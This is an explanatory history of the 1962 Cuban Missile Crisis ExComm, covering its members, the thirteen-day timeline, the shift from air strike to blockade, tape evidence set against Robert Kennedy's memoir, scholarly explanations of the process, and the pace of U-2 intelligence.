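# The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm and what a crisis window of days permits compared with one of months

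## What was the ExComm, and what set its thirteen days?

The Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, was the group of officials who advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The crisis began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The United States then blockaded the island, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled most of the American nuclear arsenal, went to its highest alert short of war. The most dangerous phase ended when Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to ship the missiles home.

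### What the Soviet Union sent to Cuba

In late April 1962, on vacation in the Crimea, Khrushchev reportedly conceived the plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. American Jupiter nuclear missiles had just become operational across the Black Sea in Turkey. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, report three motives from Soviet sources: to strengthen a nuclear force that lagged far behind the American one, to deter an invasion of Cuba, and to end a double standard under which Washington kept missiles on the Soviet perimeter but denied Moscow the same right. The fear of invasion had some basis. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and directed by the United States had landed at the Bay of Pigs and been defeated, and from November 1961 a covert American program, Operation Mongoose, aimed to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Castro accepted the missiles on 30 May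 1962.

The Soviet military proposed 24 launchers for medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs) and 16 for intermediate-range ones (IRBMs). Each launcher would have two missiles, one of them a spare. The IRBMs could fly up to 2,200 nautical miles, more than twice as far as the MRBMs. The proposal also included four combat regiments, 24 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, 42 fighters, 42 IL-28 light bombers and 12 missile boats.

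The IRBMs never arrived. The historian David Coleman, in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, counts 42 MRBMs in Cuba on 29 October, along with about 42,000 troops, 42 bombers in various stages of assembly and hundreds of short-range missiles, some of which could carry nuclear warheads.

### Who sat on the committee

When Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of 16 October, he called a meeting for 11:45 and dictated the names of the fourteen or so people he wanted. The group had no charter for the next six days. It met at the White House or at the State Department, where it often worked without the president, and people joined and left as the work required.

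Formal standing came only on 22 October. Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, a one-page presidential directive, established the committee "for the purpose of effective conduct of the operations of the Executive Branch" in the crisis. The directive made the president chairman and named twelve other regular members by office:

- Vice President Lyndon Johnson
- Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his deputy, Under Secretary George Ball
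- Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric
- Secretary of the Treasury Douglas Dillon
- Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother
- Director of Central Intelligence John McCone
- General Maxwell Taylor, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Ambassador-at-Large Llewellyn Thompson, a specialist on the Soviet Union
- Special Counsel Theodore Sorensen, who drafted the president's speech
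- McGeorge Bundy, Special Assistant for National Security Affairs

Others attended when Kennedy or the members wanted them, including Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. The directive scheduled daily meetings at 10:00 a.m. in the Cabinet Room, beginning on 23 October. By then the group had argued for a week and Kennedy had made his main choice. The committee advised Kennedy but had no authority of its own, and the directive contains no rule for voting.

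### The thirteen days

For the first seven days the administration kept its discovery secret. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a digest of the official documents, and the chronology by Chang and Kornbluh together give this sequence for the secret phase:

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Tue 16 Oct | Bundy tells Kennedy of the photographs at 8:45 a.m. The advisers meet before noon and again at 6:30 p.m., and lean toward military action. |
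| Wed 17 Oct | Debate continues at the State Department without Kennedy. Analysts find the first IRBM site. |
| Thu 18 Oct | The Joint Chiefs recommend an air strike. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko assures Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba is defensive; Kennedy does not reveal what he knows. |
| Fri 19 Oct | Two working groups draft rival plans, one for a blockade and one for an air strike. |
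| Sat 20 Oct | Kennedy favors the blockade but wants a strike ready for 21 or 22 October in case he changes course. |
| Sun 21 Oct | The National Security Council goes through the speech, the military plans and the diplomatic measures. |
| Mon 22 Oct | Kennedy's letter goes to Khrushchev at 6 p.m. At 7 p.m. the president announces the "quarantine," his name for the blockade, on television. |

The speech opened the public phase. On 23 October the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, backed the quarantine, as Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis* records, and attention moved to the ships at sea. The remaining days ran as follows in the account of the U.S. State Department, supplemented from Coleman:

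| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Tue 23 Oct | Robert Kennedy visits Soviet Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in the evening to open an informal channel. |
| Wed 24 Oct | The quarantine takes effect in the morning. Khrushchev calls it aggression, but by afternoon Soviet ships begin to turn back. |
| Thu 25 Oct | Stevenson confronts the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations in front of television cameras. |
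| Fri 26 Oct | Khrushchev sends a long letter that points toward a settlement. |
| Sat 27 Oct | A second letter asks for more. An anti-aircraft missile brings down an American spy plane over Cuba and kills the pilot. Kennedy answers the first letter, and his brother sees Dobrynin again. |
| Sun 28 Oct | Khrushchev announces over Radio Moscow that he will dismantle the missiles. |

### What limited the time

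No single deadline produced this timetable. The most obvious pressure came from the missile sites. On the evening of 16 October Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, told the advisers that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) explains that readiness mattered so much because, once crews could fire, any attempt to remove the missiles by force risked a launch in retaliation. By 20 October the intelligence agencies judged that sixteen MRBM launchers were already operational, but Kennedy still had choices to make. An air strike had become more dangerous but was still possible.

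The secret could have come out before the missile sites were finished. As long as Moscow did not know that Washington had found the missiles, Kennedy could choose when and how to act first, and a newspaper report could have ended that advantage on any morning. Bundy got the news on the evening of 15 October and let Kennedy sleep, partly because a hurried night meeting might have attracted notice. According to the JFK Library, Kennedy kept to his official schedule to avoid alarming the public. On 19 October the Pentagon, asked about a newspaper article, denied having any information about missiles in Cuba. Late the next night James Reston, Washington bureau chief of the *New York Times*, telephoned Ball and Bundy to ask about the flurry of activity in the capital. They told him part of the story and asked him to hold it. Kennedy had already set his speech for 22 October, so Reston's call did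 not determine the date, but it suggests that the secret would not have lasted much longer.

After the speech, the nearest deadline was the Soviet ships' arrival at the quarantine line. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the ExComm meeting on the morning of 24 October. The CIA reported 22 Soviet ships on their way to Cuba, Kennedy had put the quarantine line 500 miles out, and the members had picked two ships, the *Gagarin* and the *Kimovsk*, as targets for boarding. A clash at sea could be only hours away. But Kennedy had chosen both the line and the hour the quarantine began, so he had largely set this deadline himself.

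The Kennedy administration also set much of the timetable itself. On 19 October two officials, U. Alexis Johnson and Paul Nitze, drew up a schedule for either a strike or a quarantine in which every military and diplomatic step depended on "P Hour," the moment of the president's address. A strike on 21 or 22 October would have cut the deliberations to less than a week. The quarantine extended the time available. It stopped further arms from arriving and, in Coleman's account, gave Soviet leaders time to find a way to back down. On 27 October the administration shortened that time when Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that it was running out and that the United States would remove the missiles if the Soviet Union did not.

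### Thirteen days as a convention

The thirteen days run from the president's briefing on 16 October to Khrushchev's broadcast on 28 October, counting both dates. The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* page and Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days* (1969), both use this count. It is an American count, since Khrushchev had six days between learning on 22 October that Washington had found the missiles and agreeing on the 28th to withdraw them.

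The Soviet deployment and some of the American response began before the thirteen days. Soviet cargo ships began leaving the Black Sea for Cuba around 15 July with false declarations of their destinations, and the first MRBMs apparently reached the port of Mariel on 15 September. McCone told Kennedy on 10 August that he believed Soviet MRBMs were destined for Cuba. He had no hard evidence, and Rusk and McNamara disagreed with him, but on 23 August the president ordered a contingency plan in case nuclear missiles were deployed on the island. On 1 October McNamara directed the Atlantic commander to prepare for a blockade.

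The dispute continued after 28 October. Khrushchev had promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive," but the two governments disagreed about which arms this covered. Kennedy's quarantine proclamation had listed bomber aircraft among the prohibited weapons, so in early November he insisted that the Soviets also remove their IL-28 bombers. Khrushchev replied that the bombers were not offensive and that this was a new demand.

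The other dispute was over verification. Washington wanted inspectors on the ground, but Castro refused to admit them, so the two sides improvised. American warships drew alongside the departing Soviet vessels and photographed their cargo. On 8 November the Soviet negotiator reported that all 42 missiles had left Cuba.

The bombers took longer. On 12 November Khrushchev gave his "gentleman's word" that they would leave at some later date. Washington offered to lift the quarantine at once if he gave the order and removed them within thirty days, but he answered that thirty days was not enough. After American officials threatened a more drastic quarantine, Khrushchev agreed on 20 November to remove them within a month. The U.S. State Department dates the end of both the quarantine and the crisis to that agreement, while Atomic Archive dates the end of the quarantine to 21 November.

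Even that date is debatable. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, points out that several kinds of short-range Soviet missiles stayed in Cuba with thousands of troops, and that Rusk told senators in January 1963 that the crisis was "in no sense over." Coleman also accepts that Khrushchev's retreat on 28 October eased the sense of imminent danger. Thirteen days is therefore a fair measure of the period when a wrong decision in Washington could quickly have led to war, but the missiles occupied both governments for longer.

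### Two kinds of window

Hermann defines a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, "restricts the amount of time available for response before the decision is transformed," and takes them by surprise. He treats each property as a scale and puts the Cuban case near the extreme on all three. The case fits surprise least well, because he counts contingency planning as a sign that officials were not wholly surprised, and Kennedy had ordered such planning in August. On time, Hermann compares Cuba with the Korean decision of 1950, when President Truman committed ground troops five days after his first meeting on the invasion. Both cases allowed little time, though the detection of a missile already in flight would leave far less.

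In this definition, decision time lasts until the situation changes so much that officials face a different choice. Hermann expected that when time was short, the most senior officials would take over and skip the usual procedures. With little chance to collect new information, they would rely on incomplete analogies and their existing beliefs about the adversary. The encyclopedia entry *Crisis Management* (2014) adapts his scheme and contrasts a crisis with the normal case, in which officials saw the problem coming, have a long time to act and face no serious threat to core values.

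Hermann also describes situations with as much threat and surprise as a crisis but more time. He calls them "innovative" because people can search for answers and consider unfamiliar proposals. His example begins in February 1947, when Britain told Washington that it could no longer support Greece. The fifteen weeks that followed led to the Marshall Plan, the American aid program to rebuild Western Europe.

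His distinction concerns policy, but a similar one applies to technical work. A window is the time between learning of a danger and the point after which the important choices are gone or much worse. A decision-only window is too short to design, build and test anything substantially new, so people can only choose among existing options, adapt them and use them. A work window is long enough to finish, test and deploy new technical work before it closes.

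Whether a window of days is long enough depends on the task. On the evening of 18 October Robert Kennedy asked his deputy for a brief on the legal basis for a blockade, and the advisers heard the legal opinions at eleven the next morning. Preparing the armed forces took much longer. The plans, ships, aircraft and troops for attacking Cuba existed before the crisis, but Coleman notes that the Joint Chiefs could not report readiness for the full range of military action until 16 November, nineteen days after Khrushchev's broadcast.

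## How did the committee reach its decisions?

Kennedy recorded many of the White House meetings without most of his advisers' knowledge, so historians can follow much of the argument word by word. They have no tapes of the sessions at the State Department, and they depend on minutes for the 20 October meeting, at which Kennedy chose the blockade. Parts of the recordings are also hard to hear. *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), the official transcript of the first meeting, has question marks after speakers' names where the identification is uncertain, and includes a notice that all quotations should be checked against the audio.

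### The options of 16 October

After the intelligence briefing that morning, Rusk laid out two options. The United States could make a quick, unannounced air strike, or it could build up pressure through the Organization of American States, its NATO allies and a private message to Castro. According to the JFK Library transcript, McNamara then set two conditions for any strike. It had to come before the missiles were operational, because a missile that survived might be fired at the east coast. It also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites, which could kill two or three thousand Cubans.

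Rusk disputed the first condition. He argued that if the Soviets fired those missiles, the two countries would be in a general nuclear war, so the readiness of a particular missile was not the critical question. McNamara answered that nobody in the room knew how firmly Moscow controlled the warheads.

Dillon thought a sudden strike would give Khrushchev a better chance to back off than a public build-up, which would push him into promising retaliation. Bundy saw a political advantage in hitting only the missiles. Taylor mentioned a naval blockade, but as a way to keep replacements out alongside an air strike. By the end Kennedy had numbered the options: a strike on the missile sites, a general air strike, and an invasion, which his brother had added. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said. Bundy asked whether that ruled out a political approach, and someone, probably Taylor, replied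 that they would develop both.

The advisers separated for the afternoon. Naftali and Zelikow, in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, report that the Joint Chiefs agreed they would rather do nothing than strike only the MRBMs. McNamara and Gilpatric used the last 40 minutes before the evening meeting to outline three courses of action:

- a political approach to Castro, Khrushchev and the allies, which McNamara expected to fail and to rule out military action afterwards
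- open surveillance of Cuba, a blockade against further offensive weapons, and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move
- military action against Cuba, ranging from an air strike on the missiles to an invasion by between 90,000 and more than 150,000 men

The committee spent most of the evening discussing the size of the strike. The Chiefs had a rough plan for 700 to 1,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) a day for five days. Kennedy preferred to hit only the missiles, because that would be easier to defend in public and less likely to grow into a wider war. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," he told Taylor. McNamara admitted that the Pentagon had no specific plan for such a limited strike, but said one would be easy to prepare.

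The advisers also asked why the missiles mattered. When Bundy asked how much they changed the strategic balance, McNamara said the Chiefs thought the effect was substantial, but his own view was "not at all." Kennedy partly agreed, since the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities. But he had said publicly in September that he would not allow such missiles in Cuba, and he thought doing nothing now would increase the risks. This made inaction hard to defend, even for those who saw little military change.

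Robert Kennedy asked what would stop the Soviets from rebuilding the sites six months after a strike. McNamara replied that a blockade would have to follow any limited attack. He was worried that nobody had worked out what the Soviets, the Cubans or the allies would do after an attack. He asked for a paper that night setting out the alternatives and their likely consequences, with both views included if the State and Defense departments disagreed.

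Kennedy was out of the room when his advisers first looked closely at a blockade, the course he eventually chose. The recorder kept running after he left, and McNamara, Ball, Bundy, Carter and Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary for Latin America, stayed behind. McNamara explained this second course in detail. The navy would search every ship and remove any offensive weapons. He called the crisis primarily "a domestic political problem" and did not claim that a blockade was a good solution, only that the others might look worse after more work. Ball wondered whether a blockade would draw the country in further than an attack would. Carter disliked the idea of a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor and said it would be a beginning, not an end.

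### How opinion moved toward a blockade

Kennedy spent most of 17 October campaigning in Connecticut. When he rejoined the group the next morning, new photographs had shown the IRBM sites and more targets. McNamara now had five military plans. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes his explanation that the smallest had about 50 sorties and the next about 100, but that the extra targets pushed the second toward the third, which had 200. He doubted that the United States could stop at 200. At first he recommended only a full invasion, and only if the Soviets had no operational nuclear weapons in Cuba.

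Before the meeting ended, McNamara had moved away from that position and was leaning toward the blockade because it lowered the risk of large-scale military action. He expected even a strike without an invasion to kill several hundred Soviet citizens, and he thought Khrushchev would have to respond strongly.

Thompson had already argued for a blockade. He thought the Soviets were unlikely to force their way through one aimed at offensive weapons, especially if it had a legal basis, which in his experience mattered to them. He did not promise that it would work, and said the United States might well end up attacking the sites anyway, but from a better political position and with less danger of a big war. Ball objected to a strike without warning. He said it was "like Pearl Harbor" and that the allies would resent it even if a warning to Khrushchev achieved nothing.

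The committee also heard arguments against the blockade. Robert Kennedy called it "a very slow death" that would last for months while the United States stopped Soviet ships. When he pressed McNamara on whether the Soviets could keep building, McNamara conceded that they would, using material already on the island, and said that the two governments would talk in the meantime. President Kennedy had earlier made the same point about missiles already in Cuba. He feared that either course would lead Khrushchev to seize or blockade West Berlin, the Western-held part of the city, deep inside East Germany. He wanted the action that least risked a nuclear exchange and still kept some unity among the allies.

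The advisers also argued about whether a blockade required a declaration of war. Ball said a blockade would be illegal without one, and Thompson thought the Soviets would take a declared blockade more seriously. Kennedy resisted because he saw no sense in declaring war without invading.

Much of the rest of the deliberation happened outside the group. That afternoon Kennedy saw Dean Acheson, who urged an immediate strike on the missile sites. In the evening he saw Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense. Kennedy and Lovett left different accounts of their talk. Lovett recalled in 1964, from notes, that he had urged a blockade as the first step. Kennedy, dictating around midnight that same day, said that Lovett "was not convinced that any action was desirable." Lovett also remembered Robert Kennedy coming in and agreeing that they should begin with something less violent, since they could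 use more force later.

A larger meeting followed in the residence, out of the recorder's range. Kennedy then went to the Oval Office and dictated a summary. He said that opinion had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade. Only Bundy still argued for no action, saying the Soviets would retaliate in Berlin and the allies would blame Washington. The consensus was to begin on Sunday night by stopping shipments of offensive weapons, and to tighten the blockade if necessary.

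On Friday morning Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs before leaving on another campaign trip. They recommended a surprise strike, continued surveillance and a blockade. General Curtis LeMay of the air force said that a blockade would lead straight to war and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," the agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. He argued that the missiles would be hidden in the woods and the United States would fight later on worse terms. The editors, Naftali and Zelikow, point out that the medium-range missiles were far too large to hide in dense woods, though American officials did not realize this for several more days. Kennedy replied to LeMay that if the Soviets took Berlin after an American strike, his only remaining choice would be to fire nuclear weapons.

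Neither side persuaded the other. General David Shoup of the Marine Corps asked how the government could explain attacking Cuba when far more Soviet missiles had been aimed at the United States for months, but he too thought that removing the threat would take a full military effort. As the meeting broke up, McNamara asked Taylor to have the Chiefs prepare for two alternatives, one of which was the blockade.

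The consensus that Kennedy had described in his dictation also broke down overnight. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, recorded in his notes of 19 October that Bundy told the others he had slept badly, had spoken with the president, and now favored an air strike. Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor supported a strike too. The working groups for the blockade and the strike each wrote a plan, including a draft of the president's speech, then exchanged papers and criticized each other's work. To write the plans, each side had to say what it would do on the second and third days.

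### The choice on 20 October

Kennedy cut short his trip and met the full National Security Council on Saturday afternoon. Several of those present had moved more than once since Tuesday:

| Adviser | 16 October | 18 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Any strike must precede operational missiles; outlines a blockade | Rejects small strikes, then leans toward a blockade | Presents the case for a blockade |
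| Bundy | Sees advantages in striking only the missiles | No action, for fear of losing Berlin | Air strike |
| Robert Kennedy | Raises invasion | Attacks the blockade by day, prefers a less violent first step by evening | Blockade first, then a strike if building continues |
| Taylor | Large surprise strike, but no invasion for now | Air attack alone cannot stop the IRBM sites | Air strike on missiles and bombers |

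McNamara began the argument for the blockade. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), he listed its disadvantages first: it would be slow, would cause political trouble at home, and might make the country look weak. He then said it would cause the least friction with allies, avoid a surprise attack, and be less likely to provoke a Soviet response that escalated to general war. He expected that the United States would have to offer something in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles, perhaps the withdrawal of its own missiles from Turkey and Italy.

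Taylor, speaking for the Chiefs, called this the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them. McNamara answered that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. The Chiefs now planned 800 sorties, which he estimated would kill several thousand Russians. Two days earlier he had spoken of several hundred. He also expected the strike to lead to an invasion.

Robert Kennedy proposed that the United States blockade Cuba first, wait briefly for the Soviet reaction, and destroy the missiles if work on them continued. This plan removed the surprise that had troubled Ball and Carter, and it gave those who wanted a strike a reason to accept the blockade. Dillon and McCone suggested a limit of seventy-two hours. Thompson also wanted a blockade followed by a strike after a warning, and Rusk called the strike "chapter two." Gilpatric doubted that a blockade and a strike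 could be combined, and McNamara thought an ultimatum was too risky.

Kennedy chose the blockade and kept the strike in reserve. He told the planners to limit the strike to the missiles and their sites, although Taylor again asked to include the bombers. He also put off other decisions. Ball wanted the blockade to cover fuel, but Kennedy preferred to wait, perhaps a week. When Adlai Stevenson urged him to offer the naval base at Guantánamo and the missiles in Turkey, he sharply rejected giving up the base but was willing to discuss the missiles later.

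Kennedy considered an air strike once more on Sunday morning, in a small meeting with General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the tactical air forces. Sweeney could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile. Taylor had been telling Kennedy this since Tuesday, but Sweeney was the officer who would run the attack.

### From the quarantine to 27 October

The committee handled the quarantine in the same piecemeal way. In the transcript of its first formal meeting on 23 October, edited by Zelikow and May, the members planned to stop the *Kimovsk* first because its 70-foot hatches could take missiles. They would count it as a success if a ship turned around or proved to have weapons, but disabling a ship that had none would be a bad start. They declined to choose a second ship until they had dealt with the first. When reporters asked whether military action would come next, officials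 had repeated the president's words about further action. One speaker compared the quarantine to throwing down a card "in a game which we don't know the ending of."

On 27 October the group met in the morning, afternoon and evening to decide on the next step, and Kennedy argued against most of the members. In his second letter, Khrushchev had asked for the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Bundy, Nitze and others said that a trade would look like selling out an ally and would damage NATO. Kennedy thought most of the world would consider the offer fair, and that he could hardly justify invading Cuba if a trade would have removed the Soviet missiles there.

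Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would return to the terms of his first letter after publicly asking for more, but Thompson persuaded him to try them anyway. Thompson thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion.

That afternoon Taylor reported that the Chiefs recommended a large air strike by Monday 29 October, followed by an invasion, unless there was clear evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. Kennedy also held off on retaliating for the loss of the American plane, although the group had agreed on 23 October to answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible.

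President Kennedy settled the most delicate matter with about eight advisers, whom he took into the Oval Office between the afternoon and evening meetings. They agreed on what Robert Kennedy would tell Dobrynin, including a secret assurance about the Jupiter missiles. Johnson, McCone and the other members who were not there did not know about the assurance when the full committee resumed its discussion that night.

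### The memoir and the tapes

For years readers knew these meetings largely through the participants' memoirs, above all Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, compared Kennedy's memoir with recordings of the meetings and found that it was often misleading. Three of the differences concern how the group made its decisions.

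The memoir presents Robert Kennedy as an early and steady opponent of an air attack. On the tape of the first evening, however, he asked whether the country should "get it over with, and take our losses," and whether it could find a pretext, such as an incident at Guantánamo or a plan to "sink the *Maine* again or something." (The loss of the battleship *Maine* in Havana harbor helped start the war with Spain in 1898.) According to the minutes, he was still speaking on 20 October of the last chance to destroy Castro. The memoir is partly right, since he warned on the first morning that bombing would kill many people and, according to Meeker's notes, said on 19 October that a sudden attack was against American tradition. But he changed his mind during the week, as others did, and the memoir makes his position seem more consistent than it was.

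*Thirteen Days* and the tapes also differ on the reply to Khrushchev on 27 October. *Thirteen Days* credits Robert Kennedy, supported by Sorensen, with the idea of answering the first letter. On the tapes, Bundy, Thompson and others proposed versions of it too, and the president still doubted that the question of Turkey would go away.

Robert Kennedy wrote that other duties often kept Secretary of State Rusk from the meetings, but the recordings show that he attended nearly all of them. He was the first to set out options on 16 October, and on the 20th he argued for the blockade from prepared notes.

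The tapes are a biased record because Kennedy knew when the machine was on. They also leave out the late meeting of 18 October and the small gathering on the evening of the 27th, where participants made important choices. Historians still need notes and memories to study those meetings.

### Three explanations of the process

The psychologist Irving Janis used the ExComm as his example of a group that decided well. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he defined groupthink as members of a close-knit group wanting agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically, and he blamed it for the failure at the Bay of Pigs. In his account, much the same team did better in 1962 because Kennedy had since changed the procedures. Members questioned matters outside their own departments, outsiders gave their views, subgroups worked separately, and the president stayed away from some sessions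 so that people would speak freely.

There is good evidence that the group debated its options openly. Bundy argued for three different courses in five days without losing his place in the group, and the exchange of papers on 19 October made each side answer its critics. But the need for secrecy explains some of the procedures. Kennedy went to Connecticut and the Midwest to keep his schedule looking normal, and the group moved to the State Department after Bundy warned that repeated White House meetings would be harder to conceal. Secrecy also reduced the expertise available. On the first morning Kennedy wanted only a few people at the State Department to know, including Thompson and another Soviet specialist, Charles Bohlen. Bohlen then left for his new post in Paris because a delay might have attracted notice.

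Janis also wrote before the tapes were public and relied on memoirs that Stern has since shown to be unreliable. The first day looks less impressive on tape, since the president came out in favor of a strike before anyone had worked out its consequences. The group didn't settle on a strike that day, partly because McNamara insisted that they write out the consequences and partly because Kennedy had several days to change his mind.

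In the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow compare three ways to explain a government's actions: as the choice of a single rational actor, as the output of organizations that follow routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and powers.

Military routines on both sides explain much about the committee's options. Carter told the group that the launchers in Cuba stood in the same four-in-line pattern as those in the Soviet Union, which helped American analysts recognize them. The American military wanted to remove every threat to its own aircraft and bases, so each new target made the planned strike larger. There was no specific plan on 16 October for the limited strike Kennedy wanted, and two days later McNamara considered such a strike almost pointless. Kennedy could still resist the routine, and on 20 October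 he ordered a missiles-only plan over the Chiefs' objections.

The bargaining account fits the outcome of that meeting, in which supporters of both courses got part of what they wanted. It predicts less well what each adviser would want, since the secretary of defense led the case for restraint and the secretary of the treasury wanted an attack. It also does not fit 27 October, when no coalition made the decision and Kennedy held to a possible trade that most of his advisers opposed.

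In *Talk at the Brink* (2012), the sociologist David Gibson examines the group's conversations and argues that it could agree on a blockade only when it stopped discussing one of the worst consequences: if the blockade failed, the United States might have to bomb missiles that the Soviets had meanwhile made ready to fire. In his account, members interrupted each other, changed the subject or left the scenario unfinished rather than refuting this danger, and the blockade came to look more acceptable than it had at first.

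The tape of 18 October shows the committee leaving a question without a full answer. Robert Kennedy was pressing McNamara on what would happen once the Soviets had finished their missiles behind the blockade. Bundy, who had a speech to give, interrupted to ask how the discussion would proceed, and the meeting turned to arrangements for the afternoon. McNamara never finished his answer at that meeting, though nothing suggests that Bundy meant to prevent it.

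Two days later the group discussed the danger openly. The National Security Council minutes show Kennedy saying that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, and Rusk asking whether the United States dared to attack sites that were already working. Taylor replied that leaving the missiles in place was riskier. This counts against a strong version of Gibson's claim, at least for the final meeting, but a weaker version holds up better. On 16 October McNamara had insisted that any strike come before the missiles were ready. By the 20th some of them were, so he opposed an ultimatum. But Kennedy kept the strike as a possible second step, and the minutes contain no explanation of how it could be carried out without the risk McNamara had described on the first day.

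## How fast did intelligence arrive, and what did it miss?

The committee's argument about an air strike depended on which missiles in Cuba could already fire, and the answer changed almost daily as new photographs came in. It had taken about a month to get a U-2 over the right place, but the results then arrived quickly. The plane flew over western Cuba on Sunday 14 October, and Kennedy heard the result at 8:45 on Tuesday morning.

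### From a convoy to the president

In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal study finished a month after the missiles were discovered, Lehman (1962) traces the evidence back to two observers in Cuba. On 12 September, one saw a convoy in Havana carrying long objects under canvas. He later told interrogators that the objects resembled SS-4s, a type of Soviet medium-range ballistic missile. On 17 September, the other saw a convoy moving toward San Cristobal, in western Cuba.

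Reports from two people came through a refugee interrogation center near Miami. The CIA circulated the first on 21 September and received the second on the 27th. Analysts thought the two people might have seen the same convoy, and between 1 and 3 October they prepared a request for photographs of the San Cristobal area.

The Special Group, the senior officials who reviewed reconnaissance flights over Cuba, took up the request on 9 October. Lehman blames the delay of seven to ten days on paperwork that the CIA had devised for flights over the Soviet Union, where speed mattered less. Kennedy approved the flight, but cloud delayed it until the 14th. The pilot flew at an angle to his planned track, but the two paths happened to cross over San Cristobal.

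From that point the process took hours. CIA's *Part II*, a collection of documents from the crisis, includes a memorandum by Ray Cline, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, that gives the times:

- **15 October, 5:30 p.m.** Cline returns to his office and finds photo interpreters and military analysts waiting. They agree that they have found a base for missiles with a range of more than 350 miles.
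- **6:15 p.m.** Cline tells Carter, who is running CIA while McCone is away, at a reception.
- **About 9:30 p.m.** The analysts telephone to say that the range is probably 700 miles and possibly 1,000.
- **About 10 p.m.** Cline calls Bundy and then Roger Hilsman at the State Department, talking around the subject because the line is not secure.
- **16 October, about 8:30 a.m.** Cline speaks to Bundy again and leaves for the White House with a missile expert.

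Cline wrote this account on 27 October, after Kennedy had heard a rumor that CIA had known about the missile bases for days before telling him. Cline therefore had a reason to show that nobody had delayed. Lehman gives much the same times for the evening, but he also worked for CIA.

The first identification was incomplete. Arthur Lundahl, the director of the National Photographic Interpretation Center, reported at least 14 canvas-covered trailers, each about 67 feet long, and four probable launchers. Trailers of that size could carry either a missile that could reach Savannah and New Orleans or one that could reach Washington. Two days later, the analysts had settled on the missile that could reach Washington.

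### How many missiles were ready?

During the summer, U-2s had flown over Cuba about twice a month. On 16 October Kennedy authorized as many flights as the analysts needed to cover the whole island, and six flew the next day. They found a second group of MRBM sites, near Sagua La Grande in central Cuba. Two of the flights passed over the same site an hour and three-quarters apart, and 35 vehicles had arrived in between.

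With each batch of film the agencies revised their estimate of when the missiles could fire. The CIA documents contain these successive versions:

| Estimate | MRBMs | IRBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Oct, McCone to the advisers | First missiles ready in one or two weeks | No date |
| 18 Oct, 9 p.m. | 16 missiles on 8 launchers ready now; probably 32 missiles within a week | 8 launchers in December |
| 19 Oct, 8 p.m. | 8 launchers ready now, 8 more within a week | First site within six weeks, second in late December |
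| 20 Oct, estimate of US options | 16 launchers ready now | 4 launchers within six weeks, 4 more in eight to ten |
| 20 Oct, 10 p.m. | Emergency firing possible from four sites; full readiness between 20 October and 1 November | Between 1 and 15 December |

Estimates of missile readiness changed partly because the meaning of "operational" changed. On 18 October it meant that crews could fire within 18 hours of an order, and two days later it meant eight hours or less. The late report of 20 October distinguished an emergency launch of some missiles from full readiness, which meant that a site could fire four missiles together and reload within four to six hours. At one San Cristobal site, the launchers and missiles were still bunched together in a field. The same day's briefing notes for Kennedy listed eight missiles as probably ready to fire immediately, while the estimate of US options counted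 16 launchers as operational.

These figures affected how much time the committee thought it had. On 17 October McNamara and Taylor opposed talks with Moscow because talks would give the Soviets time to finish the missiles. By the following evening the first sites were apparently ready, and this had become an argument against attacking at all. Early on the 18th McNamara, alarmed by photographs of the IRBM sites, had telephoned McCone at home, wanting more prompt and decisive action. Within a few hours he had moved toward the blockade.

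Washington had more time to respond to the IRBMs. Analysts could see launch pads and bunkers under construction at Guanajay, near Havana, but no missiles or support equipment. A blockade could still keep the missiles out, and the quarantine came weeks before it would have been too late.

Low-level flights began on 23 October, the day after the president's speech, partly to persuade the public. On 18 October Kennedy had asked whether an untrained person would recognize missiles in the U-2 photographs, and Lundahl had said probably not without low-level pictures. Such flights could hardly have begun earlier without warning the Soviets. The captions in Atomic Archive's *Briefing Photographs of the Cuban Missile Crisis* show what briefers could now present, including an MRBM launch site at San Cristobal on 25 October and a warhead bunker under construction there. The analysts issued nine supplements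 to their joint evaluation of the missile threat between 20 and 28 October, an average of one a day.

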